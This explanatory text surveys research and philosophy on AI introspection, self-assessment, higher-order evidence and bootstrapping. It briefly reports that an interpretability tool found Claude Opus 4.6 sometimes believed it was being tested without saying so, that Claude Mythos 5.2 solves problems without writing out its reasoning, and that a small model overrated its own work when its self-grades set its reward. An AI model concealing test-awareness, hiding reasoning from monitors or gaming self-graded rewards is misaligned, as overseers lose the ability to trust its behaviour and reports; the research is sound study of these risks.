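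Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could have read the same text and drawn the same conclusion. They compare the case to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but not by introspection. They propose that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method available to an outsider that requires no more computation. This requirement is called privileged access.

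They tested four GPT and Gemini models on the temperature question. The models nearly always said their temperature was high when asked to write a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models that were shown the same sentence and told what kind of sentence the prompt had requested, and neither group did better than chance.

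Lindsey's definition also rules out the temperature case, because it excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output. He also requires the model to represent that it is in a certain state, not just express the state. If an injection makes a model finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", it may simply have made that word the most likely continuation. Lindsey thinks that asking the model whether it detects anything unusual gives indirect evidence of this representation, but he doesn't claim to have shown it directly.

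Singh and colleagues insist on this second-order step. They note that a program could print "My activations were altered" whenever the total size of the activations passed a threshold. Its reports might be accurate, and they would use information unavailable to someone who could see only the text, but the program wouldn't represent its own states as states. Gemma's circuit is more complicated than a threshold, since it responds to many kinds of pattern, but that doesn't settle whether it represents them in the sense that Singh and colleagues require. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it is about how the reports arise.

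In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that the lightweight approach is far too permissive because self-regulation is everywhere in complex systems. She also criticises a related definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, under which a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. A laptop, for example, measures its own temperature, slows down when it gets too hot and may display a warning. The warning accurately describes an internal state that caused it, but few people would say that the laptop introspects.

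Kammerer and Frankish can reply that heat isn't a mental state, but Comșa and Shanahan can't, because their definition covers internal states of any kind. Requiring privileged access doesn't solve the problem either, since a built-in sensor may well use fewer resources and be more accurate than anything an outsider could use. Song and colleagues suggest that their definition could exclude states that are too "low level", but they would then need a rule for deciding which states those are.

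Zakharova also argues that a language model has no continuing subject whose states it could introspect. A novelist can write a convincing diary for a character even though no such person exists to have the thoughts in it. She also holds that someone who is genuinely introspecting can't be mistaken about whose state it is, whereas a model's judgments rest on text that could equally describe another system. The injection experiments avoid part of this objection because the evidence isn't in the text. But Qwen readily reports injections in another model, which suggests that, at some layers, the signal doesn't identify whose activity has changed. Neither argument shows that a model gains no information about its own states, and an epistemic advantage depends on that information.

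Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue the opposite, that language models may introspect better than people do. They reject five objections, including that models merely imitate language, that models deny having inner experience, and that reinforcement learning distorts their self-reports. The Gemma results partly support them on the denials, since removing the model's refusal pattern increased its correct detections much more than its false alarms. The results also show that the worry about training is reasonable, because training seems to have hidden some of the information.

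They also suggest that models' skill at recognising patterns could give them better theories of the mind than people have. A better theory might make a model's descriptions of itself more accurate, but it wouldn't give the model privileged access, because an outsider with an equally good theory could apply it to the same evidence.

### The model's report against an outside reading

Whether a model has privileged access depends on what the outsider can see. Someone who saw only the prompt in Lindsey's experiment could only guess whether he had injected a concept, and would be right 50% of the time if half the trials contained an injection. Opus 4.1 would do slightly better, at about 60%, because it would correctly report a fifth of the injections and give almost no false alarms.

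Some other apparent examples of privileged access disappear when the model is compared fairly with an outside predictor. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models answered factual questions after reading a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The original researchers measured from each model's activity how strongly it held the correct belief, sorted the results into three levels, and showed the model some examples before asking it to predict the level for new cases. Llama 3 70B got 46% right. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that was given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the model's activity as it read the passage. The classifier got 50% right. Gemma 3 27B got 48% right, and its classifier got 57%.

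The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Song and colleagues accept this as evidence of privileged access, although the model needed special training. Singh and colleagues add that the first model may be simulating how it would respond, which wouldn't require any representation of its own states.

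The result also depends on limiting the outsider to records of past behaviour. An outsider who can run the first model could ask it the original question and see what it does. This would take about as much computation as asking the model for a prediction, and would usually be more reliable. By Song and colleagues' definition, the first model would then have no privileged access.

An outsider who can read the model's activity may do better than the model's own report. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the logit lens found strong signs of an injection in trials where the model's most likely answer was "no". It used very little computation and didn't need the last few layers. Similarly for confidence, Orgad and colleagues' classifiers found more errors from activations than the models' own verdicts did. Both methods depended on information the model had already computed, but they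 extracted more of it than the model reported.

Anthropic has built a more general tool for reading a model's activations from outside, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The method starts with two copies of a model. One learns to turn the activations at a single point into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

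When Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods. This was necessary because the training rewards good reconstructions rather than true descriptions, so a description could include a false detail and still help the second copy reconstruct the activity.

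These tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more effort into reading activations directly. It already monitors its models with tools that translate their activity into text, but doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

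None of these studies directly compares a model's own report with an outside reader on the same injected concepts and with the same amount of compute. An outside reader may take a lot of compute to train, whereas asking the model takes only a short prompt. But some readers need little compute once built. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that needs only a single fixed mathematical operation at each layer to show which concepts a model is representing.

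The distinction between insider and outsider is also less clear for Anthropic's written descriptions, because the part that writes them starts as a copy of the model it reads. With enough training, a model might learn to describe its own activity equally well. It would have privileged access only if it could do so more reliably than a separate copy given the same activations and amount of computation.

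## When the self-assessment rejects a sound conclusion

A system's assessment of its own work can miss information that the system contains, just as a model can report no injection when its activity reveals one. So it isn't obvious that a system should always drop a conclusion that its own assessment rejects. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Agolli (2026) explores this problem with an imaginary case.

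An AI agent looks for security flaws in a widely used software library. It traces how one function handles input from untrusted users and correctly infers that an attacker could use the function to run commands the library should block. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator hasn't found a specific error, and this investigation is sound, but the agent can't tell that. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, reasonably accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes that the function is unsafe.

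If an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify the belief. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia. Agolli argues that the obvious remedy, a veto that requires the agent to withdraw every conclusion its self-assessment rejects, can make the agent worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound, even if its self-assessment is generally reliable.

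### Three views on what should give way

The library's source code is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether the function is unsafe, while the warning is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether the agent reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains the difference with a pilot called Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, but it would be reckless for her to head out over the Pacific.

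On defeat views, Aisha should give up her belief about the fuel, because the risk of hypoxia removes the justification the gauges gave her. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a similar pilot who is 50% confident of having enough fuel before reading the dials. If she learns that hypoxia has made her reasoning no better than chance, she should go back to about 50%. This seems sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual rules of probability. Before take-off, the pilot would have said that such dial readings make it very likely that there is enough fuel, and that the later state of her brain doesn't change how likely it is. If she follows those earlier probabilities, she should stay confident.

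On the right-reason view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, Aisha should instead give up the judgment that her belief is unjustified, because a rational person can't be mistaken about what rationality requires. If the gauges support her conclusion, she should believe both the conclusion and that the gauges support it. Critics find this dogmatic because it lets her carry on as if she had never noticed her altitude.

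Level-splitting views say that Aisha can rationally keep both her belief about the fuel and her doubts about the reasoning behind it, a combination called epistemic akrasia. The gauges still justify the belief, and her altitude justifies the doubts. The main objection is that she could then use her own conclusions to argue that her reasoning must have been fine, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

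Even if akrasia is irrational, that alone doesn't justify a veto, because an agent can end the conflict by giving up either the belief or the judgment. On the right-reason view, the agent in the software case should keep its belief.

### Deferring as a policy

A better argument for the veto doesn't depend on which of these views is right. In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio imagines Lobelia, who is staying in a mountain hut and correctly works out who committed the crime in a real forensic case. A friend who is an expert in expedition medicine then tells her that she has hypoxia and has probably reasoned badly. The friend is mistaken, and Lobelia keeps her belief.

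Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that Lobelia may still know who did it. She criticises Lobelia because the tendency that leads her to ignore this warning would also lead her to ignore accurate ones. It would be better to give up a belief only when the warning is accurate, but Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people can't do this. Climbers check their knots every time because a mistake they haven't noticed can't prompt them to check. Lobelia can either keep her beliefs whenever she gets such a warning or give them up every time. If 90% of the warnings are accurate, giving up her beliefs works out better. If she had learned only that there was a 10% chance of hypoxia, keeping them might be better.

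The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield draws a similar distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but is habitually late. The best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, but because the person tends to run late, the best plan to make is to leave at 10. Likewise, the best plan to follow may be to keep a belief if the reasoning was sound, even though the best plan to make is to give it up when warned.

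Agolli accepts this argument for any agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, but thinks some AI agents might be able to tell them apart. Experiments have found that models' activations contain information about errors that the models miss in their own verdicts, and that a model's internal confidence affects whether it changes its answer. An agent might therefore have an internal signal that reflects how sound its reasoning was and affects which conclusions it keeps, even though its self-assessment can't use that signal. Agolli calls such an agent dissociated.

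### A thousand warned conclusions

Suppose an evaluator warns an agent that 1,000 of its conclusions are ill-founded, meaning that the reasoning behind them was unsound, and 90% of these warnings are correct. Then 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded. The agent gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each ill-founded one it keeps, and scores nothing for those it gives up. For simplicity, suppose also that all the well-founded conclusions are true and all the ill-founded ones are false.

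Giving up every conclusion scores 0. Keeping every conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800. If these were the agent's only options, the veto would clearly be right.

Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it is left with 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones and scores +50.

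The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal, but it has its own cue, such as a favourable result from a rough check of the reasoning. Agolli divides the 1,000 conclusions as follows.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What the agent does | Self-assessment's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
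| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment approves all 60 conclusions that have the cue, because 40 of them are well-founded. It rejects all 940 that lack the cue, because only 60 of those are well-founded. It is therefore correct about 40 of the conclusions it approves and 880 of those it rejects, or 920 out of 1,000.

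A veto would change what the agent does only in the second row, where the agent keeps 101 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects. Of these, 57 are well-founded and 44 are ill-founded, so discarding them all would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

Most of the self-assessment's good record comes from the last row, where it correctly rejects 836 conclusions that the agent was giving up anyway. Its wrong rejections are concentrated in the disputed cases, where the signal is present, because the signal usually accompanies sound reasoning.

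The self-assessment's 920 correct judgments are less impressive than they sound, because a rule that rejected every warned conclusion would be right 900 times. The signal is more accurate overall, with 950 correct, but Agolli's point doesn't depend on that advantage. If the two numbers in the third row were swapped, the self-assessment would be right 937 times and the signal 933, and the self-assessment would still be wrong about 57 of the 101 conclusions it vetoed.

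### Training for agreement

A developer could reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, instead of building in a veto. Agolli objects that an agent can increase agreement by getting worse. It might learn to abandon sound conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, or its self-assessment might come to approve whatever conclusions the agent keeps, which Agolli calls an echo.

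A conflict between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment doesn't show which one needs correcting. Suppose an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent keeps the conclusion even though its self-assessment rightly rejects it. This agent is akratic in the same way as the one that found the software flaw, but it should give up its belief.

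Agolli also compares two groups of agents, each with 1,000 warned conclusions, of which 100 are well-founded. The agents' self-assessments reject all 1,000, but each group keeps 140. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are well-founded, and in the second, 45 are. A veto would lower the first group's score from +50 to 0 and raise the second's from −50 to 0. An echo would raise the number of correct verdicts in the first group from 900 to 950 and lower it in the second from 900 to 850. Conflicts are equally common in both groups, so a rule based only on conflicts can't separate the group it helps from the one it harms.

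Experimental evidence indicates that rewarding a model for approving its own work can make its self-assessment less accurate. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had Llama-3.1-8B summarise news articles and grade its own summaries from 0 to 1. When they used the model's grade as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' quality, measured by comparison with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. When they used measured quality as the reward instead, quality was about 0.20. The model overrated its summaries by about 0.55 on average when its grades didn't affect its reward, and by 0.92 when they did. The experiment used a small model and did not train it for agreement.

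Training for agreement can also work well. In the usual method, described in *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for training language models to be consistent with themselves, researchers have a model generate answers, keep those that pass a consistency test, and train the model on them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), Li, Shrivastava and colleagues kept the answers that agreed with the model's own later verdicts, and trained the model on those answer-verdict pairs. Agreement rose from 60% to 93% in the model Alpaca-30B. Its answers improved by 16% and its verdicts by 6.3%, although the researchers gave it no correct answers to learn from.

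Li and colleagues had to stop the model from reaching perfect agreement by approving everything. In some tasks, they also asked it for a wrong answer, which a consistent model should later reject. In others, it had to choose between its own answer and an alternative, presented in random order. They suggest the method works because an answer is more likely to be right when the model also endorses it on review. That is plausible if the model's answers and verdicts have different errors, but not if the same misconception produces both.

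Later results with this method were mixed. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' probabilities for possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones. On an instruction-following test, training for agreement lowered a Gemma model's area under the ROC curve from 0.78 to 0.59. On a coding test, it raised a Qwen model's from 0.66 to 0.93, but ordinary training on answers marked right or wrong reached 0.94.

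Rodriguez and colleagues also found a fault in how earlier studies measured agreement. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model is much more likely to say "helium" than "oganesson", although it may judge both to be correct. Oganesson's low probability reflects how rarely people mention it, not a disagreement. Their method corrects for this and also trains on marked answers. They then checked that the models' verdicts hadn't become less accurate, and in most cases the verdicts had improved. This check was necessary because, by Agolli's argument, worse verdicts could also have raised agreement.

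### Checking instead of withdrawing

Agolli proposes that when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion, the agent should examine that conclusion further but not automatically withdraw it. A developer should let the self-assessment veto conclusions only if there is evidence that this would make the agent better at telling sound reasoning from unsound among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

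People who doubt their own judgment often recheck a conclusion instead of simply dropping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. A sensible doctor would become somewhat less confident in the diagnosis and recheck the case or ask a colleague.

To show when checking is worth the cost, Agolli supposes that the agent can report the 140 conclusions it keeps to other investigators. A well-founded report earns a point and an ill-founded one loses a point. Before reporting a conclusion, the agent can pay 0.2 points for a check that always reveals whether the reasoning was sound, and then report only if it was. If the conclusion has a probability *q* of being well-founded, the average scores are

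report without checking = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1,

check first = *q* − 0.2.

Checking first is better if the chance that the conclusion is ill-founded, 1 − *q*, is more than 20%. That chance is about 44% for the 101 disputed conclusions and 3% for the 39 that pass the self-assessment. The agent should therefore check the disputed ones and report the others straight away.

| How the agent handles the 140 conclusions it keeps | Score for reports |
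|---|---|
| Withholds the 101 disputed ones and reports the other 39 unchecked | 37 |
| Reports all 140 unchecked | 50 |
| Checks all 140 | 67 |
| Checks the 101 disputed ones and reports the other 39 unchecked | 73.8 |

Most of the self-assessment's rejections in this group are wrong, but they are still useful because they show which conclusions most need checking. An echo would lose this information unless the system kept the old verdict as a separate flag. In the software case, the agent could run the suspected attack on an isolated copy of the library. Until then, it could mark its finding as contested and put off any action it couldn't undo.

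A developer could also remove the conflict by letting the self-assessment use the internal signal. It would then approve all 101 disputed conclusions, since slightly more than half are well-founded. Giving it evidence of how often the agent had been right to keep its conclusions would have the same effect. Agolli adds that the self-assessment must keep its own methods of checking, because otherwise it could just repeat the judgments it is supposed to check.

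### Whether any current system fits the argument

The numbers in the example are invented, and no study has found a current system with the separation that Agolli's argument needs. Experiments on internal signals have measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. A signal that tracked only correctness would not distinguish sound reasoning from an invalid method that reached the right answer. No one has shown that an internal signal continues to guide a model after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to the model's self-assessment. The separation may also be only partial, since models' stated confidence loosely matches their internal confidence.

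Agolli suggests testing for the separation by changing one thing at a time. If researchers change the internal signal but not the warning, the agent should change which conclusions it keeps but not its verdicts on them. If they change the evaluator's track record but not the signal, the verdicts should change, but the agent should still keep the conclusions with a strong signal.

Such a result would also be evidence that the agent really has two conflicting attitudes. A model might answer one prompt by writing that a function is unsafe and another by writing that its analysis doesn't justify that conclusion, without believing either statement. Agolli argues that the objection to the veto holds even if only the outputs of two processes conflict, since the veto would discard the same sound conclusions.

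### The case for deferring anyway

The best reply in favour of automatic deference is that errors may cost more than the example assumes. Agolli counts keeping an ill-founded conclusion as exactly as bad as keeping a well-founded one is good, whereas Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief does more harm than a true belief or knowledge does good. If each ill-founded conclusion costs *w* points instead of one, the scores become

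following the signal = 95 − 45*w*,

following the signal with a veto = 38 − *w*.

The veto scores higher than following the signal alone once *w* is more than about 1.3. At *w* = 2, the veto scores 36 and following the signal alone scores 5. When *w* is above about 2.1, following the signal alone is worse than giving up every conclusion. This supports a veto for an agent whose mistakes could delete records or move money. In the software case, however, overlooking a real flaw might be much worse than raising a false alarm, which would favour keeping the conclusion.

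A developer might also be wrong to think that the agent has a useful signal. Suppose the signal appears for 14% of conclusions, whether or not they are well-founded. An agent that followed it would keep 14 well-founded conclusions and 126 ill-founded ones and score −112, even with *w* back at 1. A real signal would gain only 50 points over giving up every conclusion, so the developer would need to be about 69% sure that the signal was real before relying on it. Nobody has found such a signal in a current system, so for now it makes sense for an agent that receives a credible warning to give up the conclusions it can't check.

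Neither point justifies discarding conclusions that the agent can check easily and reliably. In Agolli's example, checking the 101 disputed conclusions earns 36.8 points however large the penalty for a false report, because the check catches every error. Given the points deducted for each check, checking is better than withholding as long as more than a fifth of the disputed conclusions are well-founded. A developer could check a sample to find out whether that many are, and how far to trust the signal.

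## A fuel gauge tested against itself

Checking a sample of an agent's conclusions shows how far to trust its internal signal only if the checker has some other way to tell which conclusions are sound. If the agent used the signal to mark the sample, the signal would get a perfect score, however bad it was. The philosopher Richard Fumerton raised this problem in 1995, and in 2000 Jonathan Vogel illustrated it with a driver called Roxanne, who checks her fuel gauge's accuracy using only the gauge's own readings.

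Roxanne's gauge works, but she has no reason to think that it does or that it doesn't. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads her reasoning over ten days:

1. Today the gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.
4. After ten days like this, the gauge has been right ten times out of ten.
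5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne's reasoning is an example of bootstrapping. She has learned nothing about whether her gauge works, because she would have recorded the same ten successes if it had been broken. Yet each step looks acceptable. She can see what the gauge reads, and people normally believe their instruments without testing them first. Step 3 follows from the first two, step 4 adds up the results, and step 5 generalises from a good record, as people do with any instrument.

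Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows that Roxanne can bootstrap without the generalisation in step 5, so rejecting that step doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then a single day's "success" proves that it is always right. He thinks the fault is that she is running a "no-lose investigation", one that she knows in advance can support the gauge but can't count against it.

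Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any and invent convincing ones if he has none. The stories turn out to be true, but the king can't learn anything from them because he arranged to hear such stories either way.

Barnett also describes a more direct self-check. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" and the stranger says yes. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%, but only because half the fools would have said no. It doesn't help Raymond tell a knight from a knave, since both would say yes. Asking a chatbot whether it is reliable has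 the same weakness.

### The problem of easy knowledge

Barnett argues that Roxanne goes wrong at step 2, when she trusts a gauge that she has no reason to think reliable. That objection seems sensible for a gauge, but a general rule against trusting untested sources would also apply to eyesight. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, sets out the difficulty as two plausible claims which, if both true, imply that nobody can have justified beliefs from perception. The first is that people need a justified belief that perception is reliable before they can have justified beliefs from perception. The second is that they need some justified beliefs from perception before they can have a justified belief that perception is reliable.

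Rejecting the first claim lets people trust their eyes straight away, but it seems to make knowledge of their eyes' reliability too easy to get. Cohen imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked. After enough cards, he concludes that his colour vision is reliable. This problem of easy knowledge can also arise from a single observation. Someone who sees a red wall could deduce that it isn't a white wall under red light. But a white wall under red light would have looked the same, so she can't tell just by looking that the lighting is normal. Wright (2010), in *Frictional coherentism?*, points out that adding a trivial inference doesn't help.

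Vogel's remedy is to forbid using a method to establish its own reliability, which would block the last step of the argument. Cohen replies that the argument fails at an earlier step. If he were justified in believing that his vision had made no errors with a long series of cards, he could hardly attribute that to luck, so he would also be justified in believing that it was reliable. But he has no good way to learn from the cards that his vision worked even once.

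Cohen argues that every step is correct but the reasoning adds no justification. If a card's looking red is a good reason to believe that it is red, the person looking at the cards can work out before the test that a card will probably be whatever colour it looks. He learns only which colour that is from the test. He already had whatever justification he has for trusting his vision. This solution implies that he had that justification before making any observations, which is surprising for a claim about how his eyes happen to work.

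Wright reaches a similar result without claiming there is evidence from the start. Every investigation takes something for granted, and checking one assumption relies on others, so he thinks people may rationally trust some assumptions without evidence. Someone who looks at a wall to find out its colour has to trust the lighting first, so what she sees can't be her reason for trusting it.

This dilemma is most serious for perception as a whole, because people can't check perception without using it. It is much less serious for a fuel gauge or a language model, because Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank, and a developer can compare a model's answers with answers that people established in other ways.

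### Sosa's two-stage answer

In his 2009 book *Reflective Knowledge*, Ernest Sosa answers the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only getting something right through competence, while reflective knowledge also requires a well-founded view of one's own reliability. People first gain animal knowledge through perception, even if they know nothing about how reliable perception is. They then form beliefs about their own reliability, and these beliefs and their beliefs about the world support one another. Neither set has to be fully justified before the other.

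Schmitt's review of Sosa's *Reflective Knowledge* describes an analogy Sosa takes from Descartes. Someone guesses that a strange text is in a code that shifts every letter by one place, and finds that a long passage then makes sense. This supports the guess, because a wrong one would almost certainly have produced nonsense. People's beliefs from sight, touch and memory could likewise have clashed, so their agreement is some evidence that these sources are reliable. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank couldn't have clashed with the gauge, because she got them from the gauge.

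Wright doubts that mutual support can do all that Sosa wants. Sosa suggests that seeing a red wall might slightly strengthen a viewer's justification for believing that the lighting is normal. Wright replies that the viewer can't rationally be more confident that the wall is red than that the lighting is normal. If she starts with an open mind about the lighting, a slight boost won't give her enough confidence for reflective knowledge of the wall's colour. Her belief about the wall would also need some reflective justification of its own before it could add any to her belief about the lighting. Even a slight boost seems wrong to him, because if asked why she thought the lighting was normal, she would have to cite the wall's appearance.

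Wright suggests that Sosa could rely on the coherence of a person's beliefs as a whole instead of a boost from one observation, though he isn't sure Sosa would accept this. That version seems more promising because a large set of beliefs from different sources has many chances to conflict.

Schmitt objects that coherence doesn't avoid the circle. If beliefs about the world can be justified only alongside justified beliefs about reliability, that requirement applies whether the justification comes from coherence or from ordinary inference. He would drop the requirement, so that people could have justified beliefs about the world without any view of their own reliability. But then he needs another explanation of why Roxanne can't bootstrap.

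### What the test is worth in probabilities

Probability theory gives a simple explanation. Let *p* be the probability that the gauge works before a test, *a* the chance that it passes if it works, and *b* the chance that it passes if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

probability that it works after a pass = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

Roxanne's gauge passes her test whether or not it works, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the result is *p*. If she starts out 50% confident that the gauge works, she is still 50% confident however many times it passes.

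The same approach shows that Roxanne's mistake is to treat ten matches she assumed as if she had observed them. Suppose the tank is equally likely to be at any of five levels each morning. A working gauge always shows the right level, and a broken one shows a level at random. If the gauge has a 50% chance of working, its reading has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, chance of being right. Roxanne can work this out before she looks, and seeing the reading doesn't change it. If she had checked the tank each day and found ten matches, she could be practically certain that the gauge works, because a broken one would have only about a one in ten million chance of matching all ten times.

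The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a similar diagnosis by Jonathan Weisberg. The fault, which he calls "feedback", is that Roxanne's intermediate conclusions support the gauge's reliability more strongly than the readings she inferred them from do. Cohen objects that a rule against feedback would let him conclude that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one, even though the second claim follows from the first. The probabilities avoid this problem because they make both claims equally uncertain.

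Now suppose Roxanne fits a second gauge. It agrees with the first 95% of the time if the first works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. One agreement raises the probability that the first gauge works from 50% to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%.

A disagreement would lower the probability to about 7%. Before the test, the chance of agreement is 62.5% and the chance of disagreement is 37.5%. Weighted by these chances, the average of the two possible results is 50%, the probability Roxanne started with. The weighted average equals the starting probability in every test, so a test that can't lower the probability can't raise it either. This is why a no-lose investigation can't provide support.

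The second gauge is less useful if it may have the same fault as the first. For example, both might rely on the same stuck float. Suppose two gauges with a shared fault agree 95% of the time, as two working gauges would. The table starts with a 50% probability that the first gauge works and shows how that probability changes, assuming each day's agreement is otherwise independent.

| Chance that the second gauge shares any fault in the first | After one agreement | After three agreements | Highest level that more agreements could reach |
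|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 66% | 67% |
| 80% | 54% | 55% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Repeated agreement between checks can rule out separate faults, but not faults the checks share. This limits the value of self-checking in language models, which tend to rate their own wrong answers as correct and often share errors with other models.

Titelbaum complains that philosophers demand an "independent" check, such as a dipstick, without explaining what independence means. Based on the formula, independence appears to be a matter of degree. A check is useful to the extent that a pass is more likely when the gauge works than when it doesn't, even if the two share some parts.

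Roxanne's readings alone could provide a little evidence about whether the gauge works. If it went from "empty" to "full" during a long drive, she would have reason to doubt it. Titelbaum rules this out by having her brother drive the car and partly refill it every day, so that the readings follow no pattern. Suppose her brother did not do this, and that a working gauge would always give a plausible series of readings, while a broken one would do so 90% of the time. Ten days of plausible readings would then raise the probability that the gauge works from 50% to about 53%.

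The formula doesn't settle where the starting probability should come from, so philosophers can accept it and still disagree about whether trust in perception needs evidence.

### Gödel's second theorem

Kurt Gödel proved a similar-looking result about formal theories. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so a theory of arithmetic can express its own consistency with a sentence meaning "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory".

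Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a sufficiently strong, consistent theory can't prove its own consistency. According to the Open Logic Project, the theory must have a suitable list of axioms and include a weak system of arithmetic called Q. Its formula for "provable" must also satisfy three technical conditions, one of which is that whenever the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.

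Consistency is an essential condition, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would therefore give us no more reason to believe that the theory is consistent than the stranger's claim to be a knight gives us to believe him.

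A consistent theory can also prove that it is inconsistent. *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) starts with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it can't disprove the new axiom, so the enlarged theory is consistent too. But the enlarged theory contains all of Peano arithmetic, so it can prove from the new axiom that it is itself inconsistent.

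Gödel's result ended the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of proving the consistency of powerful theories using a much weaker and less doubtful one. If a powerful theory can't prove its own consistency, a weaker theory contained in it can't prove the powerful theory's consistency either. A stronger theory may be able to, but that would hardly reassure someone who already doubted the original.

The theorem still allows a system to check individual answers. Checking whether a proof follows the rules is mechanical, and Lean does it routinely. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove for each individual number that the number doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. But it can't prove the single statement that no number does.

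The theorem also doesn't show that a language model can't judge how reliable it is. A model's answers don't form the kind of formal theory Gödel studied, and users mostly want to know how often the answers are right, which is different from whether they are consistent. A consistent theory can have false theorems, as the enlarged version of Peano arithmetic does. People can measure a model's reliability from outside. A model that gets 20% of its answers wrong might approve all of them when it marks its own work, but if someone compared 50 randomly chosen answers with a correct answer key, the chance of finding no errors would be about 1 in 70,000.

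## Norman the clairvoyant: does knowing that one is reliable improve one's knowledge?

A developer who grades a sample of a model's answers can learn how reliable the model is. If the model had the same information about itself, would it know the things it already gets right any better? Philosophers have long asked this about people, usually starting with someone who has a reliable source of true beliefs but no idea that it is reliable.

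### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour introduced the best-known case in 1980, and Smithies's *Reflection On* quotes the version in BonJour's 1985 book. Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects, in conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, or for or against his having one. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. He has no other evidence about where the President is, but the belief is true and his clairvoyance produced it.

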